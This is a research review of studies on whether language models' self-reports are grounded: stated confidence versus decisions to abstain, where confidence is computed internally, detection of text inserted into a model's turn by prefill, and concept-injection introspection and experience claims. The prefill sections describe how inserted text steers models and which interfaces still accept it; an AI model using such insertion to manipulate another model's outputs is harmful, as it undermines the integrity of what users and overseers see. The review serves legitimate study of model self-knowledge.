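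One of the follow-ups also asked what the model was most and least confident about, which invites it to express doubt. According to the paper, the confidence figures come from this question, but each conversation included it only once, so it's unclear how the study got figures for both the first and last turns.

The paper's claims about calibration deserve even less weight. Gemini's calibration error fell from 0.327 to 0.005 between the first and second of the separate conversations. The model couldn't have learned anything from one to the next, so a change that large points to a problem with the measurement. The paper interprets it as a natural improvement that elaboration prevents.

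## What does a model's stated confidence measure?

The natural reading of a 90% confidence rating is that the answer has a 90% chance of being right. Kumaran tests whether the rating instead mostly indicates how ready the model is to commit to the answer. The chance of being right and the readiness to commit usually go together, since a model should commit to answers that are probably right. They differ when a model would send a user a wrong answer that it rated highly.

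### Rating an answer, then deciding whether to send it

In Kumaran's two-stage experiment, the model answers a question and rates its answer before learning that it must either send the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Because the rating comes from an earlier, separate request, it can predict both whether the answer is right and whether the model later sends it.

The decision-truth gap compares the two predictions. It is the AUROC for telling sent answers from withheld ones, minus the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones:

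$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Suppose a model gives five answers:

| Stated confidence | Answer | Later decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Right | Sent |
| 0.90 | Wrong | Sent |
| 0.80 | Right | Sent |
| 0.60 | Right | Withheld |
| 0.50 | Wrong | Withheld |

The right answer has the higher rating in four of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.67. The sent answer has the higher rating in all six pairs of a sent and a withheld answer, so the AUROC for the decision is 1, and the gap between the two AUROCs is 0.33.

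The main experiment used four models, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, which answered without reasoning first. They answered factual questions from SimpleQA with four options each, and harder science and maths questions from MMLU-Pro with ten. The models rated their confidence in their answers on two verbal scales, one with ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and one from 0 to 100. Kumaran also computed each model's log-probability confidence, corrected by temperature scaling.

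Across the combinations of model and question set, the median gap was +0.13 for the phrases, +0.20 for the numbers and +0.018 for log-probability confidence. The figure for the numbers leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where more than 98% of its ratings were 100. These are the AUROCs behind the gaps on SimpleQA:

| Model | Phrases: correctness | Decision | Numbers: correctness | Decision | Log-probability: correctness | Decision |
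|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The verbal ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, but they predicted the later decision fairly well. Log-probability confidence also had a sizeable gap for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, so the contrast between the two kinds of confidence varies by model.

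In most cases, stated confidence doesn't predict a model's behaviour better than its probabilities do. Averaged over both question sets, the phrases predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.74, compared with 0.73 for log-probability confidence. For correctness, the averages were 0.59 and 0.71. The gap between the decision and correctness scores is larger for the phrases mainly because they separate right answers from wrong ones less well. Qwen's numerical ratings are an exception, since they predicted its decisions much better than its probabilities did.

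The result doesn't depend on the cautious wording of the decision prompt. When Kumaran removed that wording, GPT-4o withheld 34.6% of its SimpleQA answers, down from 72.2%, but the median gaps hardly changed (+0.16, +0.20 and +0.01).

### Whether a threshold could explain the gap

In the five-answer example, the model sent every answer it rated above 0.7. A rule like this produces a gap even if the rating is only a rough estimate of correctness, because the rating determines exactly which answers the model sends but ranks some wrong answers above some right ones.

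Kumaran compares this rival account with one in which the rating combines an estimate of correctness with a second component. That component is unrelated to correctness, but it also influences whether the model sends the answer. Both accounts predict a gap, so telling them apart requires another test.

The test removes the part of each rating that log-probability confidence can predict, because log-probability confidence was the best available indicator of correctness. Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence from log-probability confidence, then subtracted the prediction from each rating to get a residual. If answers with a log-probability confidence of 0.60 typically get a rating of 0.75, and the model rates one of them at 0.90, that answer's residual is +0.15. Kumaran argues that if the threshold account is right, residuals are only noise and should predict neither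 correctness nor the decision.

After Kumaran removed from the phrase ratings what log-probability confidence could predict, the residuals still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64. For correctness, the median was 0.49, about the same as chance. When Kumaran instead removed from log-probability confidence what the phrases could predict, the residuals predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

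This is good evidence that stated confidence shares something with the later decision that log-probability confidence doesn't capture, but weaker evidence that the shared part is a readiness to commit. The argument about noise holds only if the noise enters when the model reports its rating and doesn't affect the decision. If the model instead overestimates its chance of being right on some questions, that mistake would raise its rating and also make it more willing to send the answer. The residuals would then predict the decision but not correctness, as they did, so a faulty estimate of correctness that the model uses consistently is hard to distinguish from a separate readiness to commit.

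Kumaran also points out that the residuals sometimes predicted correctness worse than chance, with lower residuals going with right answers. The subtraction itself can produce this pattern, so it is weaker evidence against the rival account than it seems. If a model rates almost every answer 100, the line still takes more away from answers with high log-probability confidence, and the residuals then rank the answers in roughly the reverse order of that confidence. In an extreme case, Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro, the residuals had an AUROC of 0.215 for correctness. Log-probability confidence had an AUROC of 0.79, and reversing its ranking would give 0.21. A scale of ten phrases also produces many tied ratings, so a milder version of this effect probably lowered the other results. It would have lowered the AUROC for the decision as well, so 0.64 may be an underestimate, and the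 fall to chance on correctness may be partly an artefact.

### Models that reason first

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning switched on. The models answered two further sets of questions, the hardest part of SuperGPQA (a graduate-level exam) and Humanity's Last Exam, where they had to write their own answers. The gap for the phrases was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16.

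Log-probability confidence is a poor comparison here. A reasoning model has usually settled on its answer by the time it writes the option's letter, so the letter's probability is close to 1 whether or not the answer is right. To avoid this, Kumaran cut off the reasoning at 95% of its length on two of the question sets and asked for the model's current answer, but the resulting confidence was often still uninformative. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen's log-probability confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.54, against 0.70 for its confidence phrases. The median gap for log-probability confidence was about −0.03, but a signal that predicts neither correctness nor the decision also has a gap near zero.

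The model's reasoning may explain some of the match between its rating and its decision, because both requests included the full reasoning from the first step. A sentence in it such as "I can't rule out 1891" could both lower the rating and make the model withhold its answer.

### Where the number comes from

A model could produce its confidence rating in at least two ways. It might work the rating out when asked, by looking back at the question and answer. Or it might assess the answer as soon as it finishes writing it, and look up that assessment later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence for the second, mainly in Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions.

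The prompt contains a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence and finally "Confidence:". At the line break, the model has processed the answer but not the request for a rating, so any assessment of the answer at that point can't depend on the request.

The researchers first steered the model by pushing its activations towards high or low confidence at different tokens. At the line break, this changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, it worked best in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token immediately after the line break. This order is consistent with the assessment forming at the line break and then moving to the colon.

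Replacing the representation of the answer's tokens with an average taken from other questions lowered the model's confidence rating to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone partly reversed the drop.

The activations at the line break might represent the content of the answer rather than an assessment of it. To check, Kumaran and colleagues transplanted these activations from one question to another, leaving the text of the question and answer unchanged. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the model's confidence rating for a high-confidence answer, and transplants in the other direction raised ratings. Transplants between answers with similar confidence had much smaller effects.

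Finally, the researchers cut connections between tokens. In a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, cutting the colon's connection to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Cutting its connection to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than cutting its connection to an irrelevant token. In a longer prompt, cutting the connection to the line break made no difference, perhaps because the assessment had already spread through the hundred or more tokens of instructions between the line break and the colon.

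Even the successful cut left most ratings unchanged, so the model must have other ways to produce a rating. Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval of an earlier assessment as the main one. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with more duplication between tokens, in the reasoning model Magistral Small.

The assessment reflects more than the answer's probability. Six measures based on log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word, didn't change the ratings. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The ratings were still slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens,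 with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

### A decision before the model has to make one

If the model's confidence rating comes from a state that forms just after the answer, the same state might also affect whether the model sends the answer. Kumaran tested this in Gemma 4 by training two simple classifiers on the activations from just after the answer. One predicted whether the answer was right, and the other predicted whether the model would later withhold it.

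After the answer, but before any mention of abstaining, the classifier for whether the model would abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, while the one for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the information about abstention appeared only after the answer. The two classifiers used almost perpendicular directions in the activations (cosine −0.01).

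Some difference between 0.94 for the decision and 0.66 for correctness is unsurprising. The decision is the model's own output, produced from nearly the same text and without random sampling, so the activations could in principle determine it completely. Whether the answer is right also depends on facts the model may never have learned. But the state after the answer predicted the decision better than all three confidence measures combined, by about 0.12, and that does need explaining.

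To test causation, Kumaran derived a steering direction from Gemma 4's answers with high and low verbal confidence ratings. This direction partly overlapped with the equivalent direction for log-probability confidence (cosine between 0.35 and 0.48). Kumaran removed the overlap and steered the model along the remainder while it made its decision on 200 new questions.

Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it withhold more answers. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because it withheld only about 15% of its answers to begin with. So a part of verbal confidence that is separate from log-probability confidence can change whether the model withholds an answer. The remaining part of the log-probability direction also changed this, much as log-probability steering did in the earlier abstention experiment.

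This test covers only one model. In Gemma 3, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 in the relevant layers, too close for Kumaran to separate them usefully. The division between a signal for truth and a signal for commitment may therefore be much less clear in some models than in others.

### Replacing a wrong answer with the right one

Another way to test whether stated confidence tracks correctness is to change only the answer. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Wired for Overconfidence* with two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with a prefill containing the right answer and asked for the rating again.

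The model's confidence rose for some questions, but for others it fell sharply or hardly changed. If confidence followed truth, it should have risen for all of them. Zhao and colleagues focused on the questions where it fell because they wanted to find the parts of the model responsible for confident errors.

They also tried other replacements with Qwen. One question asks for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect". The table shows how much each kind of replacement lowered the model's preference for high ratings over low ones, measured as the average logit for ratings from 70 to 99 minus the average for ratings from 0 to 30.

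| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| Right answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | Board game | −8.68 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence reflects what it said rather than what is true. The drop in confidence for the right answer doesn't establish this by itself, because if Qwen wrongly believes that Feilden was an architect, an honest rating of "politician" would also drop. The last row is stronger evidence because any reasonable estimate of correctness should rate "board game" far below "politician" as an occupation, yet the two replacements had almost the same effect.

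The comparison includes only questions where the right answer had already lowered confidence, so the result may not hold for questions where it raised confidence. On those other questions, Zhao and colleagues found that the ten most important components in Qwen were all different from the ten behind the falls in confidence. The model may therefore respond to the truth of an answer through different parts of the network, at least on some questions. The average fall also varied with the wording of the request, from 3.35 to 10.63 across four versions.

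The components that raised confidence in wrong answers were mostly the same across three sets of questions. They overlapped little with the components that retrieved the answer, sharing only about three of the top ten. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the components that raised confidence may impose high confidence by default. That would help explain why stated confidence is so often high whether the answer is right or wrong, even if the model hasn't judged the answer.

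### Bets, searches and objections

If stated confidence measures readiness to act on an answer, it should predict actions other than giving the answer. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared confidence with action in seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. It measured confidence using verbal ratings, token probabilities and agreement among samples, though not all three in every test.

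In the first test, the models estimated how likely future events were, such as an AI company reaching a certain revenue. In a separate request, they saw the odds from the forecasting site Metaculus and had to bet up to $100 in line with their beliefs. A model should bet on the side that the market underprices relative to the model's own estimate. If the model gives an event a probability of 0.70 and the market gives it 0.90, the model should bet against the event. A ticket that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen costs $0.10 and is worth $0.30 by the model's estimate.

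No model bet on the right side more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. These errors aren't justified, even though learning the market's odds might reasonably change a model's estimate. If the model's estimate is 0.70 and the market's is 0.90, any compromise between them is still below 0.90, so the best bet is still against the event.

Some models may have bet on the outcome they thought more likely instead of the one the market underpriced. A model that estimated 0.70 would then bet on the event whatever the market price. Pal and colleagues first tested whether the models understood betting by offering unfair odds on a fair coin, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly. But neither side of a fair coin is more likely, so the test couldn't reveal this mistake. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from poor betting rather than a disconnect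 between confidence and action.

In the second test, the models answered trivia questions and gave their confidence. In a separate conversation, they received the same questions along with a search tool. They could use the tool if unsure, and it would always return the right answer. A consistent model should search more often when its confidence is lower, which would give a rank correlation of +1 between confidence and answering without a search. Most correlations were positive but well below +1. For Mistral Small's verbal confidence, the correlation was about zero.

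In the third test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and Pal and colleagues recorded whether it kept the answer. Models were somewhat more likely to keep answers they were more confident in. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, while the Gemini models were no more consistent than the small open ones. This test measured confidence using token probabilities and repeated samples, not verbal ratings, so it doesn't show whether stated confidence predicts which answers a model will keep.

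Better-calibrated models didn't reliably behave more consistently. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged only 0.17 across the tests, though this figure is very rough because it comes from seven models.

These results seem to conflict with Kumaran's, in which stated confidence predicted the later decision fairly well. A difference in set-up may explain this. In Kumaran's experiment, the model rates an answer and then decides what to do with it, and it can see the answer both times. The advice experiments with Gemma showed that a model's own answer has an effect just by being visible. In the search test, the model decides whether to search before it has written an answer in that conversation. If the rating comes mainly from a state that forms after the answer, that state doesn't exist yet when the model makes this decision.

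On this interpretation, stated confidence measures how ready a model is to endorse a particular answer already in the context, rather than its general willingness to act on a belief. To check this, researchers could show the models in the search test their earlier answers before they choose. If the interpretation is right, the models' ratings should then predict their choices better.

### Games in which the model states no confidence

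A model can also use information about its own knowledge without reporting it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) uses an idea from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a hard trial. The study used two games to test 17 models on science and factual questions.

In the Delegate Game, the model and a simulated teammate work together to get as many questions right as possible. Both first answer 50 questions, and the model learns which ones the teammate got right. For each new question, the model then either answers or passes it to the teammate. It should pass when its chance of being right is lower than the teammate's. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, for example, the model should answer a question it has a 75% chance of getting right and pass one it has a 40% chance of getting right.

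Ackerman had already recorded each model's answers to the questions outside the game, and how widely its probability spread over the options. A model could do well without any knowledge of itself by passing on questions that look hard to anyone. The analysis therefore used partial correlations, which measure the relationship that remains after accounting for cues that a question is hard.

The models delegated more often on questions where their probabilities were spread out, but the partial correlations reached at most 0.3 to 0.5 and varied between question sets. The models also relied heavily on visible signs of difficulty. Newer models did better. Some models seemed biased against delegating at all, and Ackerman attributes this bias to preference training.

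The result supports limited self-knowledge and narrows what the commitment account can explain. The model chooses before answering, so its choice can't depend on a state that forms after the answer. The choice is also somewhat related to whether the answer would have been right. A model can therefore act on a signal related to truth even if the confidence it would state afterwards reflects truth poorly. Kumaran's results partly support this, because every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones.

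The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before and a message saying that its previous answer, which it isn't shown, was wrong. It must now choose a different answer, which requires working out what it would have said. A model that did this perfectly would change its answer every time. Because the new prompt alone might change some answers, Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the message says only that the response was lost.

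Several models changed their answers more often after being told they were wrong, though the increase was modest. A model could also change its answers more often without predicting anything, by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or answering more erratically. Ackerman checked for signs of each strategy and found that only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers on both question sets in a way these strategies couldn't explain.

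Predicting an answer and judging it appear to be separate abilities. GPT-4o is one of the few models that passed the Second Chance Game, but in Kumaran's experiment its verbal confidence ratings were only slightly better than chance at telling its right answers on SimpleQA from its wrong ones.

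## Can a model report reliably on its own words and states?

A confidence rating is one kind of self-report, a statement a model makes about itself. A model may also claim that it wrote an earlier reply, that it meant to write it, or that it is experiencing something. Claims about authorship are the easiest of these to check, because researchers can insert text that the model didn't write into its turn and then ask whether it wrote it.

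### Inserted preferences

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. Harmless questions make the results easier to interpret, because a model that backs away from an inserted threat may be reacting to the threat without noticing that someone else wrote it. GPT-5 wrote the questions and seven rewordings of each, and 1,527 questions remained after the researchers removed duplicates. For each model, they used only the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings.

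They then inserted text in favour of one option, in one of three places:

- **Reasoning:** the model's reasoning already argues for the option and breaks off mid-sentence, so the model has to continue it.
- **Start of the answer:** the first 25 words or so of the reply favour the option, and again break off.
- **Earlier turn:** a complete earlier reply picks the option, and the user then asks for one final answer.

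The researchers measured detection and resistance. Detection meant that the model answered "not me" when asked afterwards whether any of its text had been inserted. It had to answer without reasoning first. Resistance meant that its final position went against the inserted text, whether or not it had noticed the insertion.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preference, and it never flagged untouched text as inserted. It did best on inserted reasoning, where the paper reports a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. That figure makes the result look better than it was because it averages about 35% for the insertions with 100% for the untouched text. The model missed nearly two-thirds of the inserted reasoning.

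Opus often did one of the two things without the other:

| Place of the insertion | Noticed it but went along with it | Resisted it without noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

The model resisted 48.6% of the insertions in its reasoning, so in about half of those cases it hadn't noticed them. Across eight models, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

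### Returning to a preference without noticing

A model can resist an insertion just by answering the question again. The question is still in the context, and the researchers chose questions where the model's preference was stable. Suppose the model normally scores indie games 4 points higher than blockbusters, and the inserted argument shifts the difference 3 points towards blockbusters. Indie games are still 1 point ahead, so the model picks them 73% of the time. This calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the argument. Gemma probably did something similar when it corrected most of the wrong answers researchers had placed in its turn.

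To notice inserted text, a model has to compare it with what it would have written itself, and that comparison depends heavily on style. Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning much more often when a different model had reworded it, but they resisted it about as often as before. Detection fell when the inserted text imitated the model's own replies.

Whether a model resisted the text depended mainly on which option the text favoured. Depending on the model, the odds of resisting were 6.5 to 32.4 times as high when the text opposed the model's preference as when it supported it. This is partly true by definition, because resisting a supportive text means abandoning a preference the model had expressed seven times out of seven, but we would also expect it from models that return to their usual answer.

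The detection rates depend heavily on how the researchers ask. With the most helpful prompt they tried, Opus detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Warning models beforehand increased both detection and resistance, but also made them wrongly identify more of their own text as inserted. For closed models such as Opus, Wang and colleagues had to imitate a block of reasoning inside the visible reply, which may itself have looked suspicious. Only four of the eight models detected insertions better than chance.

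### How a model tells its own turn from the user's

Inserted text is hard to detect partly because the chat template labels it as the model's own. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, studied the effect of this label inside 25 open models. They placed the same text in the model's turn, the user's turn or the system prompt and asked the model who had written it. The model had not necessarily written the text, so the experiment tests whether a model recognises the role the template assigns rather than its own writing.

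Seven of the 25 models recognised their own turn. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text was in its own turn and at most 0.07 when it was elsewhere. In 13 models, the activations for text in the model's own turn differed clearly from those for the same text in the other two places. These 13 included all seven models that recognised their own turn, which would have a probability of 0.004 if the two properties were unrelated.

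The researchers then edited this internal mark in six of the models. For text in the model's own turn, they replaced the activations along eight directions per layer with those from the same text in the user's turn. The models almost entirely stopped claiming the text as their own. The reverse edit made every model claim some of the user's messages, although the effect ranged from slight to complete. Similar edits along random directions had much less effect.

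The mark also affected behaviour when nobody asked about authorship. In a number-guessing game, the writer of one message announced that they had chosen the secret number, so the model had to work out whether to guess or wait for a guess. In models that could play the game properly, editing the mark changed which role they took.

A prefill is marked the same way as text the model generated, so a model that relies only on this mark will treat the prefill as its own. To tell the two apart, it needs another clue, such as style or possibly a mismatch between the inserted words and the activations that came before them.

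### Did the model mean to say "bread"?

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this second clue in Anthropic's Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.1. The model read a sentence and had to say the word that came to mind. Lindsey forced its reply to be a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

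He then repeated the trial, but added a pattern of activations associated with bread while the model read the sentence, before the forced reply. The text of the conversation was the same, but the model now claimed it had meant to say "bread" and invented a reason why the word had come to mind.

Lindsey ran this experiment with 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word. Injecting the matching concept significantly reduced how often Opus 4.1 disowned the word, but only in layers slightly past the middle of the network. A general disturbance probably didn't cause this, because injecting a random concept had less effect. Injecting the matching concept after the forced reply did not have a similar effect. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions, and many of the other Claude models showed smaller ones.

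Lindsey concludes that the model checks a word against its earlier "intentions", meaning its stored predictions of what it was about to say. But the injection may instead have made the sentence seem to be about bread, which would make "bread" a sensible reply. He tested whether the model could still copy the sentence word for word, but copying a sentence doesn't show what the model took it to be about. Either way, the model's claim depends on its activations before the reply, which it could not have reconstructed from the text alone.

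The model's claim "I meant to say that" is also false, since Lindsey chose the word. The claim seems to indicate that the word fits the model's earlier activations. When a word fits, the model has usually produced it, but Lindsey was able to make a word fit that the model had not produced.

Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable and usually fail. He used only a few prompts, the injected patterns may carry meanings for the model beyond the intended word, and models never encounter such injections in ordinary use. Other researchers have since repeated and criticised a companion experiment, described below, rather than this one.

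### Which interfaces still accept prefills

Anthropic used to recommend prefill to its customers. Its guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* includes a question about the model's favourite colour, in which the program starts the reply by choosing green and leaves Claude to supply the reason. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support prefill, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software company Agno. Fable 5.1's rejection of partial replies therefore continues a policy that began several models earlier.

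Anthropic has also begun to restrict changes to earlier turns. According to *Preserved thinking*, new customers can't edit the messages around a block of Claude's reasoning on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, and no customers can on Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. The stated purpose is to stop others from using Claude's reasoning to train competing models, but the restriction also makes it harder to test whether Claude notices altered turns.

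Prefill is still possible elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted it through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Anyone who runs an open model can also write any text into the model's turn.

### What a grounded self-report requires

A model can report accurately on itself without introspecting. It may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its training taught it to, and it would give the same description even if its design were different. Lindsey therefore requires the report to depend causally on the state it describes, so that changing the state changes the report.

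The state must also influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. A model that researchers steer towards bread may write several sentences about bread and then remark that it seems obsessed, but any reader of its output could reach the same conclusion. Finally, Lindsey requires the model to represent the state as its own before reporting it. If steering makes the word "love" more likely, a model asked for its thoughts might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" merely because that word is now the most probable. He doesn't claim to have shown directly that models represent their states in this way.

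He tries to meet these conditions in a companion experiment. He tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and asks whether it detects one. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time under the best settings, with almost no false alarms. The models reported an injected thought before they had written anything about the concept, so they couldn't have inferred it from their own words.

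Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this experiment on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. However, they named the right concept no more than 14% of the time at any layer. About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever concept had been injected. The models apparently detected that something was unusual and then guessed what it was.

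Some of the positive answers probably came from a greater willingness to answer "yes". At one setting, an injection also led Qwen to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported an injected thought more often than that. Lederman and Mahowald also replaced the model's earlier "Ok." with the concept word, such as "Bread." With this prefill but no injection, neither model reported an injected thought, so seeing an odd word in its own turn was not enough to produce a report.

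### Noticing a change or noticing something odd

Detecting an anomaly is different from a model recognising that someone has altered its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated the two by adding trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were unaltered. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had distinguished injections from normal trials, but they often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

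The models' reports may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Lindsey himself had suggested an anomaly detector as one possible mechanism. The criticism doesn't settle what happens in Claude, because researchers outside Anthropic can't alter its activations.

Singh and colleagues also question whether causal dependence is enough. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and depend on the internal state, but it would have no representation of itself. They want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own states, and finding it would require looking at how the model produces the report.

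Researchers found a more basic problem in earlier work that had asked models to predict labels computed from their own activations. The models' success looked like introspection, but simple classifiers given only the input words did about as well. If the label can be predicted from the input, a correct self-report doesn't show that the report was based on the model's internal state.

### Holding the state fixed and changing the words

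The converse test changes only irrelevant text and checks that the report stays the same. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible task, in which a program rejected everything they submitted. With every action, the models had to rate how unpleasant their state was, from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress").

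The models could use a tool described as relieving "processing strain" by resetting their internal state, but it did nothing. After they used it, their ratings dropped by an average of 1.17 points, although the task was no closer to completion. A neutral tool that checked the system's status had a smaller effect in every model. Opus's ratings dropped by 1.48 points after the first tool and 0.00 after the neutral one. The first tool's description alone produced the effect, even when the tool's response was neutral. When the models were instructed to ignore such language, the effect persisted in two of the four.

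Part of the drop may be regression to the mean. The reset tool's description told models to use it when they noticed strain, so they may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. That wouldn't readily explain why ratings stayed lower over whole sessions with the reset tool than with the neutral one.

Szeider points out that the description may have changed some internal state in the models, in which case their reports could be faithful. Even then, the ratings would be useless for judging how the task was going. To show that a report is unfaithful, and not just sensitive to wording, researchers would need to measure the state separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that anxiety-inducing prompts raise models' scores on anxiety questionnaires and that relaxation prompts partly reverse this. Showing that those reports are unfaithful would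 also require a separate measurement.

Context can also help a model report a state accurately. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injecting a concept barely changed a model's answers when the model received no explanatory document. When it received a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, it identified 39.9% of injections, with only 0.8% false alarms. With a poetic document, its probability of answering "yes" was 47% even without an injection. An increase in positive reports is therefore hard to interpret without trials in which the reported state is absent.

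Stated confidence partly signals a readiness to commit. In Gemma, it passes the causal test, since transplanting activations changed the rating while the text stayed the same. Passages of Shakespeare raised Qwen's stated confidence, so Qwen's rating fails the stability test.

### Prompts that lead models to describe experience

Reports of experience are the hardest to test. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) asked seven models from 2024 and 2025 to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding their output back into their input. After each model replied, the researchers asked it what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. A judge model then classified each answer by whether it claimed an experience.

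The experiment used three controls, each with 50 trials per model. In one, the model first wrote about the history of the Roman Empire. In another, it first generated ideas about consciousness. In the third, it received only the final question.

After the self-referential prompt, the two GPT models and three Claude models claimed an experience in every trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 66%. In the controls, six of the seven models almost never made such claims. The exception, Claude 4 Opus, claimed an experience in every trial when given only the question, in 82% after the Roman history and in 22% after the ideas about consciousness.

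### A disclosed state, a role or an effect of training

On one interpretation, attending to its own processing puts the model into a state that it then reports. The main evidence comes from an experiment in which Berg and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the same prompt, suppressed or amplified features labelled as deception and role-play, and then asked the model whether it was conscious. It said yes in 96% of trials when they suppressed these features and in 16% when they amplified them. They argue that amplifying role-play should have made the claims more common if the model were performing.

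The same steering affected answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The average truthfulness score was 0.44 with suppression and 0.20 with amplification. Berg and colleagues take this as a sign that the features concern honesty in general. But both scores come from interventions, so the difference could arise only because amplification makes the model less truthful than usual.

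*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) objects that steering shows only that a report depends on the internal representation that produces it, not that it depends on the experience it describes. The model might also be repeating how people describe themselves without representing this as a performance, in which case the deception features would have nothing to detect. Berg and colleagues list this possibility among their study's limitations.

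The context may instead suggest a role. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises an account by Shanahan and colleagues (2023) in which a model acts as a character, and the same model can play one that claims to be conscious or one that denies it. The self-referential prompt tells the model to stay with "the present state" and to avoid abstract, third-person explanations. A standard disclaimer, such as "As an AI language model, I do not have direct subjective experience", is close to the kind of explanation the prompt rules out. None of the controls had this restriction. A better control would keep the restriction but direct the model to concentrate on something else, such as a candle flame.

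Berg and colleagues reply that different companies' models described the state in similar terms, which they wouldn't expect if each model were performing separately. They asked each model for five adjectives and measured how similar the answers were. Similarity averaged 0.657 after the self-referential prompt and 0.628 after the Roman history prompt. The difference is small, and models that have just read the same unusual instructions could easily choose similar words. The very strong statistical significance is also misleading, because the test treats 9,591 pairs as independent when they come from only about 140 answers.

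Training could account for both the claims and the denials. Models learn from a huge amount of human writing about inner life, and developers then train many of them to deny having one. Berg and colleagues cite work by Perez and colleagues in which a large base model, before any such training, consistently agreed with the statement "I have phenomenal consciousness". Suppressing the deception features might only weaken the effects of that later training. However, the same steering produced no claims after the control prompts and had little effect on violent, sexual or other restricted content.

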